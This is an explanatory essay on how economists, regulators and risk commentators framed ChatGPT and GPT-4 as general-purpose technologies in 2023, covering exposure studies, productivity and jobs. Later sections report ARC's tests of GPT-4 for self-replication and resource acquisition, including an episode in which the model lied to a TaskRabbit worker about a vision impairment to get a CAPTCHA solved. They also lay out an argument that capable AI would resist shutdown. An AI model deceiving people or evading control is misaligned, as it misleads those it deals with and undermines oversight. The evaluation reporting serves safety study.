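# Public concern about ChatGPT and GPT-4 as general-purpose technologies: how media and researchers framed the risks in 2023

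## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two meanings of "general-purpose"

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. GPT-4 is a more capable model that OpenAI launched on 14 March 2023 and offered to paying subscribers through ChatGPT. Over those months, the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) went from a specialist subject to front-page news. In 2023, economists, AI researchers, critics, companies and lawmakers all described the new models as "general-purpose", but they did not all mean the same thing by it, and each group associated the term with a different danger or promise.

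### What the models were

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can then write, answer questions and produce code. Word suggestions on a phone keyboard work on the same principle, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023) explains. Large language models are much bigger, with hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the biggest in 2023 had hundreds of billions. Nobody has to label the training text by hand, because the next word in each document serves as the right answer.

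A model trained only in this way continues text, which is not always helpful. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. OpenAI therefore added a second stage, which it described when it launched ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022). The company started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate scoring model, and adjusted the chatbot until it produced replies that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

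Little of the technology behind ChatGPT was new in November 2022. OpenAI had released GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in 2020, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), and the company described ChatGPT's training as almost the same as that of an earlier model, InstructGPT. The release gave the public a free chat window that anyone could open.

OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT also gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and explained why this was hard to fix. The feedback stage of training contains no independent check on truth. Training the model to be cautious makes it refuse questions it could have answered. Training it to imitate sample answers misleads it, because those answers reflect what the human trainer knows, while the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned.

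GPT-4 had the same fault, but less often. It could take in images as well as text, though at first the public could use only text input. OpenAI's main evidence of progress was the model's scores on exams written for people. On a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, a licensing test for American lawyers, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, and GPT-3.5 a score of 213, at about the 10th. On the semifinal exam of the USA Biology Olympiad, the score rose from 43 to 87 out of 150, or from around the 32nd percentile to the 99th or above. The gains were uneven, and both models scored 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American school pupils take for university credit.

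Martinez (2024) observed that perhaps no other GPT-4 capability received as much publicity as its bar exam result, but questioned the reported percentile. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), summarising that work, reports that GPT-4 scored at the 68th percentile among people who sit the exam in July, a more representative group, and only at the 15th percentile among qualified lawyers on the written parts. Still, a gain of 85 points in one model generation is large whichever comparison group is used. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had found that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of a practice multiple-choice paper correctly, where guessing would give 25%. It predicted that a model would pass that part "in the near future", less than three months before GPT-4 was released.

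OpenAI had been able to forecast some of this. As a developer spends more computing power on training, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here *C* is the computing power used in training and *L* is the final error. The constant *c* is the error that would remain however much computing power the developer used, while *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to smaller models (*b* is negative, so the error shrinks as computing power grows). OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But a model's prediction error doesn't show which abilities it will have, and OpenAI wrote that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict". The company kept the model's size, training data and computing power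 secret for competitive and safety reasons, so outsiders in 2023 mostly based their arguments about GPT-4 on what it did when they tried it.

According to the University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, by late 2026 AI models could finish in minutes tasks that would take a skilled professional a full day.

### From November 2022 to December 2023

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free "research preview".
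- **2 February 2023:** Press reports put ChatGPT's users above 100 million.
- **6 February:** Google announces Bard, a rival chatbot.
- **14 March:** OpenAI launches GPT-4; on the same day Anthropic, another American AI company, introduces its chatbot Claude.
- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter that calls for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.
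- **30 March:** A developer releases AutoGPT, a program that has a language model break a goal into smaller tasks and attempt them.
- **30 May:** Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **14 June:** The European Parliament adopts its position on the EU's planned AI Act.
- **11 July:** Anthropic opens Claude 2 to the public through a website.
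- **18 July:** Meta releases Llama 2, a model that others can download and adapt.
- **30 October:** US President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **1–2 November:** The British government hosts an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **6 December:** Google introduces Gemini, a family of models that work with text, images, audio, video and code.
- **8 December:** EU negotiators reach a provisional agreement on the AI Act.

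### One word, two definitions

In economics, a general-purpose technology is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. This summarizes the definition in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. Steam and electricity are the standard examples, but the list in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also includes the factory system and chemical engineering, which are not machines. A technology qualifies because of its effect on a whole economy, often over decades.

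A technology needs more than wide use to count as general-purpose. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast such technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while people were still adopting it. Once the market was full, output per hour stayed at its new, higher level, but growth fell back to its old rate. A general-purpose technology has a longer-lasting effect because people keep inventing things with it. Calling AI general-purpose is therefore partly a forecast. *AI and the Economy* (2026) says that AI meets all three conditions, but says only that the indirect effects "may prove" much larger than the immediate ones.

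Regulators apply the term "general-purpose" to a single model. They mean AI that can do many different tasks and be built into many products, whatever its maker intended. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts this kind of AI with a system trained only to spot faulty components on a production line. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the similar example of a bank's model that predicts whether a borrower will default but cannot also chat with the bank's customers.

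*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to how developers build the two kinds of system. The developers of the loan model start with a task and past cases with known outcomes, while the developers of a large language model start with text and no task except prediction. The model's abilities are a by-product of this training, and users discover them afterward. GPT-4 could draft prose, discuss a photograph and debug code without any change to the underlying model.

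AI can meet either definition without meeting the other. The fault detector and the loan model, for example, are not general-purpose AI. But if thousands of such narrow models spread through factories, banks and hospitals, improved year after year, and led each industry to new products, machine learning would be a general-purpose technology, even though no single model was general-purpose.

Gato, a Google DeepMind model, is the opposite case. It could play games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm, so it was general-purpose in the regulators' sense, which concerns what a model can do. But Google DeepMind kept it in-house, and a model that never leaves one company cannot transform an economy. (Gato might fall outside the wording of European law, which exempts models in research use before they reach the market.) A commercial failure would be a clearer example. If a company put a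 GPT-4-like chatbot on sale in Europe and found a dozen customers, the chatbot would still count as general-purpose AI, because the test in the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) depends on the computing power used in training and the kind of output, not on sales or productivity.

Both definitions mention that other people build on the technology. By mid-2023, the language-learning company Duolingo, the online school Khan Academy and Be My Eyes, a service for blind people, all had products based on GPT-4. An economist sees such products as further inventions, while a regulator is more likely to see the faults they inherit. European campaign groups quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that several hundred applications could rely on one general-purpose system, and that any failure in it would appear in all of them.

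Economists shorten "general-purpose technology" to GPT, which adds to the confusion because the letters in GPT-4 stand for "generative pre-trained transformer". Regulators had not settled on a term either. Some, including the European Parliament in 2023, preferred "foundation model", which Stanford researchers popularised in 2021 for a model trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses. Companies and the British government spoke of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, though there was no agreed way to identify them. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) pointed out that one cannot say a system does many tasks without first deciding what counts as a distinct task. Translation from French and translation from Welsh, for example, could count as one task or two. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power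 Jurisdictions* (2026) found only eight definitions of "general-purpose AI", compared with 27 of "generative AI" and 13 of "large language model".

Wang and colleagues doubt that the "general-purpose" category is a good target for regulation. The same model can write a children's story with unsuitable material, a contract that cites nonexistent law, or code that opens a security hole. These dangers have little in common beyond the model, so anyone describing what was worrying about ChatGPT in 2023 had to choose among them.

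### Frames, and the four narratives

Communication scholars call this selection "framing". Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* sets out the usual definition, which Robert Entman gave in 1993. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in order to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is in the wrong and what should be done about it. Writers do this through placement, repetition and tying the subject to symbols their readers already know. A frame can mislead even if it contains nothing false, because attention to one aspect draws attention away from others.

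Writers could accept GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 points and still frame its significance in different ways. One could treat it as news about the price of legal work. Another could focus on the speed of the change, and ask what a model two generations later would do and who would control it. A third might worry about the client whose lawyer trusts an invented precedent, and a fourth might welcome cheap advice for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

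Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Abraham Bernstein, Steffen Staab and Anita Gohdes sorted the debate over generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) into four such stories, which they called narratives, in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), from the Berlin university where Gohdes teaches, summarises them:

- The **existential risk** narrative warns that future AI could escape human control, with consequences up to human extinction.
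- The **effective accelerationist** narrative favours rapid development, on the ground that AI will help to solve global problems and that its risks are minimal.
- The **immediate societal risks** narrative puts current threats, such as deepfakes, environmental costs and unequal access, ahead of dangers it regards as speculative.
- The **balanced risks** narrative asks for one system of governance that deals with both existential and immediate risks.

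Gilardi and his co-authors suspected that commercial, political and other interests might lie behind these narratives, and that whichever narrative became dominant could skew research and policy. They gave this as a reason for empirical study.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a similar set of positions, comparing one text each from existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established group concerned with existential risk, warned of a future AI more intelligent than people and with its own goals, and called for an internationally coordinated halt or strict control. The investor Marc Andreessen, in a 2023 manifesto, saw the danger in stagnation and over-regulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute, a critical AI research centre, wanted technology that is accountable to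 marginalised communities, and the freedom to refuse systems that harm them.

The agreement between the two maps is only weak confirmation. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose their three groups before looking for texts to represent them, so they could hardly have found a different number. We also cannot tell from a single manifesto how many people held a view, or how consistently they held it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's text dates from 2025, and people's positions may have hardened since 2023. The four narratives are best taken as labels for arguments, since many people in 2023 held parts of more than one.

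The economists focused more on how AI would affect work and growth than on whether it was safe, so none of the four narratives quite covers their view. That view comes first below, followed by sections on the existential, immediate-risk and accelerationist positions. The accelerationist section also covers other doubts about the fears. The balanced narrative has no section of its own because it combines the others' arguments.

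## The economic view: models that would spread through most kinds of work

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg published their definition of a general-purpose technology in 1995, and Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar developed it in a 2005 book on long-term growth. Its three conditions (wide spread, continuing improvement and further inventions) reinforce one another. When electric motors improve, it becomes worthwhile to design more machines around them, and the factories that buy those machines pay for the next motor. Further inventions are usually slow and expensive because a firm often has to work out new procedures before it gains much from the technology. Economists call this work co-invention.

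On 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4 launched, four researchers argued in *GPTs are GPTs* that large language models met the definition of a general-purpose technology (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). They estimated how much of Americans' work could go faster with such a model and called this quantity "exposure". Economists have since used their ratings in productivity forecasts.

### How the study scored a job

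The team used O*NET, a United States government database that describes occupations. Their version covers 1,016 occupations, split into 19,265 tasks. It also lists 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general actions that several occupations can share. For instance, a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter and an online merchant who works entirely on a computer both execute sales or other financial transactions.

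For each task or activity, a rater judged whether access to a large language model could cut the time required by at least half, at equal quality. Equal quality meant that the recipient would not notice or care that the worker had used a model. The rater had to assume that the worker had average skill and a laptop, and that the model could process about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year unless someone supplied it.

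The team put a task in class E0, no exposure, if the model could not halve the time needed or would lower the quality. Class E1, direct exposure, was for tasks that a worker could do in half the time with ChatGPT alone, such as translating a text or summarising a document of medium length. Class E2 was for tasks that ChatGPT alone could not speed up enough, but that software built on top of it could. Such software might search a company's own files or fetch current facts from the internet. The team also put tasks that needed a system for reading or creating images in E2.

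The researchers then turned the labels into three scores for each occupation. If *N* is the number of tasks in the occupation, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the numbers in the two exposed classes, then:

$$\alpha = \frac{E_1}{N} \qquad \beta = \frac{E_1 + 0.5\,E_2}{N} \qquad \zeta = \frac{E_1 + E_2}{N}$$

Alpha counts only what a chatbot can do alone, and the team treated it as a lower bound. Zeta assumes that all the extra software exists, so it is an upper bound. Beta gives half credit to tasks that need that software, because someone has to pay to build it. The paper's best-known figures use beta.

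An invented job, a housing officer who looks after rented flats, shows how the scores work. O*NET classes some of a job's tasks as core and others as supplemental.

| Task | Kind | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Write letters to tenants | Core | E1 |
| Summarise a short complaint | Core | E1 |
| Find the landlord's rule on a question in its own files | Core | E2 |
| Check a tenant's case against this month's benefit rates | Core | E2 |
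| Compile the monthly report from internal data | Core | E2 |
| Inspect flats for damp | Core | E0 |
| Summarise an eighty-page building survey | Supplemental | E2 |
| Copy details from scanned forms | Supplemental | E2 |
| Show new tenants round | Supplemental | E0 |
| Repair door locks | Supplemental | E0 |

There are two E1 tasks and five E2 tasks, so alpha is 20%, beta is 45% (20% plus half of 50%), and zeta is 70%. The officer is among the workers with at least half their tasks exposed under zeta, but not under alpha or beta.

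The scores also depend on how tasks are weighted. The team gave every task equal weight in some results and gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones in others. Double weighting raises the officer's scores to 25%, 50% and 75%, so beta just reaches the 50% threshold even though the officer's job, pay and prospects haven't changed.

### What the study found

On the beta score, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The first abstract reported those two figures, but the body of the paper gives a much wider range. On the human labels, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but up to 49% did once all the added software was in place. The 3%, 19% and 49% figures measure nearly the same thing for the same workforce, but they give different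 weight to exposure that depends on added software, most of which still had to be built.

The March 2023 abstract of *GPTs are GPTs* gave the 80% and 19% figures, but no separate figure for a model without added software. By August, Eloundou and colleagues had added that a model alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks, compared with 47% to 56% with extra software, and that they made no predictions about when firms would develop or adopt such models. The abstract published in the journal *Science* in 2024 replaced the 80% figure with a range. Roughly 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by models with simple interfaces, and just over 46% could when current and likely future software is counted. This range summarizes the evidence better, but it came more than a year after the headline numbers.

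Exposure mostly rose with pay and education. O*NET sorts occupations into five levels by the preparation they need. At the lowest level, which includes dishwashers, no workers were in occupations with a beta score above 0.5. The share was 34.5% at the fourth level, where jobs such as graphic design typically need a bachelor's degree, and about 26% at the fifth, which includes lawyers and pharmacists. Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks, including stonemasons, short-order cooks and professional athletes. Earlier research on automation had found that routine work was most at risk, so these findings gave a different group of workers reason to take notice.

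The study found lower exposure in occupations that rely heavily on science and critical thinking, and higher exposure in those that rely on programming and writing. Yet Daniel Rock, one of the four researchers, named scientists among the workers whom language models were much more likely to affect, along with lawyers, analysts and technologists, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Both statements can be true because the statistical analysis compared jobs that were alike in their other skills, and scientists also write and program a great deal.

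### Were GPTs really GPTs?

The team concluded in the abstract that the models "exhibit traits of general-purpose technologies", and went further in the introduction, saying that they are general-purpose technologies. The evidence for this is uneven. To show that the models kept improving, the team relied on other people's research and on GPT-4's exam scores, which is reasonable, since few people in March 2023 doubted the improvement.

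The paper measures the models' potential for widespread use. Eloundou and colleagues did not systematically study who was using the models, though they cited commercial surveys that suggested growing use. Even a perfect measure of potential use would not establish that the models are a general-purpose technology. A rater in 1900 would have found that nearly all occupations could use electric light, yet Baily and colleagues used the light bulb as their example of an invention that is not a general-purpose technology.

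The evidence is weakest for further inventions. The team took the gap between alpha and zeta as a sign of what software built on the models could add. Across all tasks, the gap averaged 0.32 on the human labels and 0.42 on GPT-4's. But raters put a task in class E2 if they found it "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time, so the gap reflects what raters in early 2023 thought developers could build. The paper describes a few products that already existed, including GitHub's coding assistant and a legal research tool from Casetext, but doesn't use them in the calculation.

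Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which was selling the technology they found to be widely useful. That interest is a reason to check the work, though it does not show which way any errors run. The choice of raters may matter more. The contractors who did much of the labelling knew the models well from reviewing GPT outputs for OpenAI, but they did not come from a wide range of occupations. They had to judge the work of immunologists and tax preparers from one-line descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that this could bias the labels, and that barbers came out with "reasonably high exposure". They also acknowledge that most of the analysis fails if jobs don't break down into separate tasks.

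OpenAI was not unusual in this. *Working with AI* (2025), which measured how well generative AI suits different occupations, came from researchers who all worked at Microsoft at the time. Much of the data on actual use comes from Anthropic.

GPT-4 also labelled every pairing of task and occupation. The researchers had adjusted its instructions until its answers matched a sample of their own, so its agreement with people is not independent confirmation. On direct exposure, which is whether a chatbot could speed up a task, people and GPT-4 gave matching labels 80.8% of the time. But people put about 15% of tasks in that class and GPT-4 about 14%, so random labelling in those proportions would have matched about 75% of the time. Although these shares are similar, people and GPT-4 largely disagreed about which tasks belonged in the class. The reported figures imply that they both chose the same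 task in only about 5% of cases, or a third of the tasks that people chose. They agreed more closely once added software counted, and the researchers treated the human labels as their main results throughout.

The totals may therefore be more trustworthy than the ranking of particular jobs, which worried readers look up first. GPT-4 rated mathematicians, among other occupations, as 100% directly exposed. Interpreters and translators ranked highest on the human labels, at 76.5%.

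### From "exposed" to "at risk"

The researchers defined exposure to cover both help and harm. A translator who can work twice as fast may earn more, lose clients or take on work that nobody could previously afford. The Decoder, a technology news site, fairly subtitled its account "Higher-paying jobs more affected by language models", but then wrote that jobs relying on science and critical thinking were "less at risk". The study had measured time saved, which can help or harm a worker.

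Context could also mislead readers. Quartz (2026) quoted the 80% figure accurately, but in an article about what the collapse of manufacturing jobs could teach white-collar workers, where readers will probably take it as a forecast of job losses. Researchers also drew stronger conclusions from the ratings. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used the team's task categories to sort jobs by "automation potential". It put 29% of jobs in a group where AI could not replace workers at all, and another 29% in a group where AI could automate less than half the work.

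Researchers also blurred the line. Eloundou and colleagues suggested that writers might become freelancers with less secure work before their jobs were fully automated. Their paper ended with a joke conclusion, made of words beginning with G, P and T, that described the models as "gutting professional management".

### Evidence from actual use

By 2025, economists could study how firms and inventors had used the technology. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, concluded that generative AI had "considerable potential to qualify" and appeared to meet all three conditions. Their evidence included patents, which, according to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, covered applications in more than 21 areas between 2000 and 2023, including 32,780 patents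 in software, 5,994 in life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance. Patents are firmer evidence of further invention than what a rater imagines, but these are heavily concentrated in software, and many patents never lead to a product.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues returned to the question in spring 2026 in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. Their evidence shows that estimates of AI's spread depend heavily on who counts as a user. The US Census Bureau found that about 17% of firms used some form of AI in March 2026, while the consulting company McKinsey had reported 88% in November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, in which nearly all firms are small, while McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large corporations. Among workers, the polling company Gallup found at the end of 2025 that half had used AI at work, but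 only 13% used it every day. Overall, AI use was probably widespread but light.

Use was also more concentrated than exposure had been. Anthropic matched millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to the tasks in O*NET. Computing and mathematical occupations had the most conversations relative to their size, with scientists close behind. Baily and colleagues report that occupations making up 87.6% of American employment had a share of conversations roughly equal to or below their share of jobs. One company's customers may not be typical, but these results are far from showing a technology already used in most kinds of job.

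The case for further inventions had become much stronger since 2023 and now included assistants inside office software, tools that connect models to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork. Programmers could hand whole jobs, such as finding and fixing a fault, to agents like Anthropic's Claude Code, which edits the files itself. Programmers were also inventing on a small scale. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that generative AI led them to experiment more with new libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code for building software, and to combine them in new ways.

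Baily and colleagues looked for falling costs as well as better test scores, because better results from a bigger budget don't raise productivity. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months until 2024. A graphics chip that cost $349 in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion operations a second, and one that cost $299 in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion. They also considered whether generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", which makes research cheaper, as the microscope did. They found suggestive evidence that generative AI is both this kind of invention and a general-purpose technology.

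The paper itself uses the word "suggestive" and concludes only that there is strong evidence for the *potential* to be either. Few economists in this debate now dispute that the technology improves and that people build on it. It is still unclear whether it changes how ordinary firms work, outside software and the largest companies.

### Productivity

Studies of single tasks have found large gains in customer service, business consulting and software development (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, *Miracle or Myth?*, 2024). But a large gain in one task can be a small gain for a whole economy. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), starting from the exposure ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*.

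His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over or assist by the average cost saving on those tasks. About 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, were exposed to AI. He assumed firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or about 4.6% of all tasks. The average saving was about 14% of a task's total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a rise in productivity of roughly 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

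The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs and what the formula leaves out are in dispute. The 23% came from research on computer vision, a different technology, and the savings came from early experiments with chatbots. Agents that complete whole jobs could raise both figures. The larger limitation is that the calculation covers only savings on work that people already do. Acemoglu left out major scientific discoveries made with AI because he did not expect them to matter much within ten years. Those who think AI is a general-purpose technology expect the largest gains to come from new inventions, a channel that Calvino and colleagues specifically name. If they are right, his estimate is too low for the long run, though it could still be about right for the first decade.

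The history of computers gives some support to the idea of a delay. Baily and colleagues note that the surge in productivity from computers came roughly fifty years after the invention of the transistor, and they expect firms that were digital from the start to gain first. But this argument fits disappointing figures as well as good ones. Weak growth in the late 2020s could mean that firms are still reorganising, or that few gains are coming. Baily and colleagues also point out that earlier digital technology, including machine learning, is already part of the normal growth rate, so generative AI must contribute as much as its predecessors did just to keep growth where it was.

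There are signs of a productivity gain in some American industries. Finance, information, and professional and business services together produce more than 40% of US output with about 20% of the country's workers. Axios reported in *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) that their output kept growing for three years while their employment shrank. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, argues that these industries have driven a surge in productivity across the economy. Output per worker did rise, but this doesn't show that AI was the reason, because firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic could shed staff without losing output.

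### Jobs

The argument about jobs centres on the same industries. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers attribute the gap more to employers not hiring people than to layoffs.

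The size of the gap depends heavily on which years set the trend. The report used growth from 2005 to 2019, a period that includes the financial crisis. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extended the steadier growth of 2015 to 2019, about 1.9% a year, and found a gap twice as large. The fall of 700,000 is a count, so it does not depend on the choice of trend.

The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline. It began in April 2023, a month after GPT-4's launch, and an earlier count by Axios put the peak in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Hardly any employer could have reorganised around a language model by then. Something else must have started the decline, and the report's researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. AI could still have prolonged it. Axios also observed in *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor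 market is fine* (2026) that these industries rarely lose jobs outside a recession.

Comparing work that is more and less affected by AI gives better evidence than looking at totals. In industries where AI use is widespread, entry-level posts' share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the broader economy. Federal Reserve research cited by Baily and colleagues found that growth in demand for computer programmers slowed noticeably after ChatGPT's release. Both results fit the idea that AI is doing work that firms once gave to beginners. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, so the workers most exposed to AI were often also the most exposed to those cuts.

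Research on graduates has the same difficulty. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, judged that new data on degree subjects, employment and earnings strengthened the evidence for AI's role, but still considered the correction in technology hiring part of the explanation. A week later, Hale (2026), in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, covered a report that AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. The headline overstated this finding by suggesting that AI had no effect, which is the opposite error to reading "exposed" as "lost".

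RAISE US was set up to help displaced workers, so it has a reason to find displacement. It started with more than $500 million to spend on retraining and similar programmes, and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its partners in the industry might prefer to hear that retraining will deal with displacement.

AI may also affect pay without reducing the number of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment company Apollo, used records of what people did with Claude, whereas earlier studies had used ratings of what they might do. It compared occupations with heavy use to the rest, before and after ChatGPT's release, across 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth in the heavy-use group fell by 6.7% relative to the others, but there was no detectable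 effect on employment. This kind of comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that affected those occupations after 2023, so the cause is less certain than the fall itself.

The pattern was also not what one would have expected from the 2023 ratings. In those ratings, exposure was highest in well-paid professional work, but Edlich and Slok found the largest decline among service workers and no significant effect on top earners.

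## The view that general AI could escape human control

The breadth of the new models frightened people for two reasons. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that many feared for jobs, because one model could write code, draft legal documents and analyse data. Others feared that such models were a step towards AI more intelligent than people, with "potentially dire consequences".

People who feared that AI could escape human control often used "general" in another sense. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would be "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Unlike the regulators' term, AGI depends on how well a system does its tasks as well as how many it attempts. Much of the argument in 2023 was about how far GPT-4 was from that level and how soon a later model would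 reach it.

### The argument, step by step

The documents of spring 2023 each gave part of an argument that starts with what GPT-4 could do and ends with humans losing control of AI. GPT-4 provided evidence for some of the steps.

1. Models are becoming competitive with people at general tasks. *Direct evidence:* GPT-4's exam scores and the range of work it could do.
2. Developers will build systems that surpass people at almost everything. *Partial evidence:* GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5, but one jump can't show that the improvement will continue.
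3. Such systems will pursue goals on their own over long periods. *Weak evidence:* developers could put GPT-4 in a program that let it act, but it handled long tasks badly.
4. Nobody knows how to make sure that a system's goals are the intended ones. *Partial evidence:* OpenAI's training reduced GPT-4's false and harmful answers without eliminating them.
5. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist control. *Almost no evidence:* GPT-4 failed a test of this kind.
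6. Competition stops any one developer from pausing to solve these problems. *Some evidence:* the circumstances of GPT-4's launch.
7. People could lose control for good, and might not survive. *No evidence.*

The conclusion needs every step, or something close to it, so modest doubts compound. If someone accepts the first step and gives each of the other six an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of the final outcome is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 60% a step, it is about 5%. Two people who disagree only mildly about each step can therefore reach very different estimates of the danger. Defenders of the argument in 2023 mostly replied that even a 5% chance of losing everything would be intolerable.

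### GPT-4's system card

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 that described the model's risks and what the company had done about them. More than 50 outside experts had helped to probe the model. Most of the risks listed were familiar, such as false statements, bias, disinformation and privacy. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts probably favoured risks that already preoccupied academics and AI companies.

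In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI discussed "risky emergent behaviors", meaning troubling abilities that appear as models become more powerful. It was most concerned about models that could make and act on long-term plans, or gather power and resources. OpenAI reasoned that a system will fail at its goal if it is shut down too early or can't get the minimum resources it needs, so survival is useful even when the goal doesn't mention it.

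The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers asked whether this program, with a cloud server, a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. They also tested it on separate tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding its traces on a server. The versions they tested were ineffective at copying themselves.

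One episode from these tests, however, gave this view some support. GPT-4 contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. (A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.) The worker asked, laughing, whether it was a robot. ARC had the model reason in writing, and it wrote that it should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. This is a small example of what people who hold this view expect, a false statement that served a task. But people had set the task, and OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the examples in the card. The Future of Life Institute later cited the episode as a sign of danger and left out GPT-4's failure to replicate itself.

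ARC's test is good evidence that early versions of GPT-4 could not replicate, but weaker evidence about the version the public used. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and did not have the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, and released the model before this had happened.

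OpenAI also studied how the launch might affect its competitors. It worried that a race would lower safety standards and bring powerful systems sooner, and it had already spent six months on safety work before the release. It recruited expert forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly would each reduce this acceleration. OpenAI launched in March without the further delay. It noted that quiet publicity had limited effect when people could easily try a new ability for themselves, and it called its forecasting methods experimental. The episode matters for step 6 because OpenAI went ahead even though it had identified racing as a danger and had advice on how to reduce it.

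### "Sparks of AGI"

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) the week after GPT-4's launch. They went further than OpenAI had, arguing that an early version of the model could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete form of AGI.

The researchers distrusted standard tests because the questions might have been in GPT-4's training data, so they invented unusual ones. They asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code, to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 did well across mathematics, programming, medicine and law, but did badly where an answer needed planning ahead, because it wrote one word after another and could not go back.

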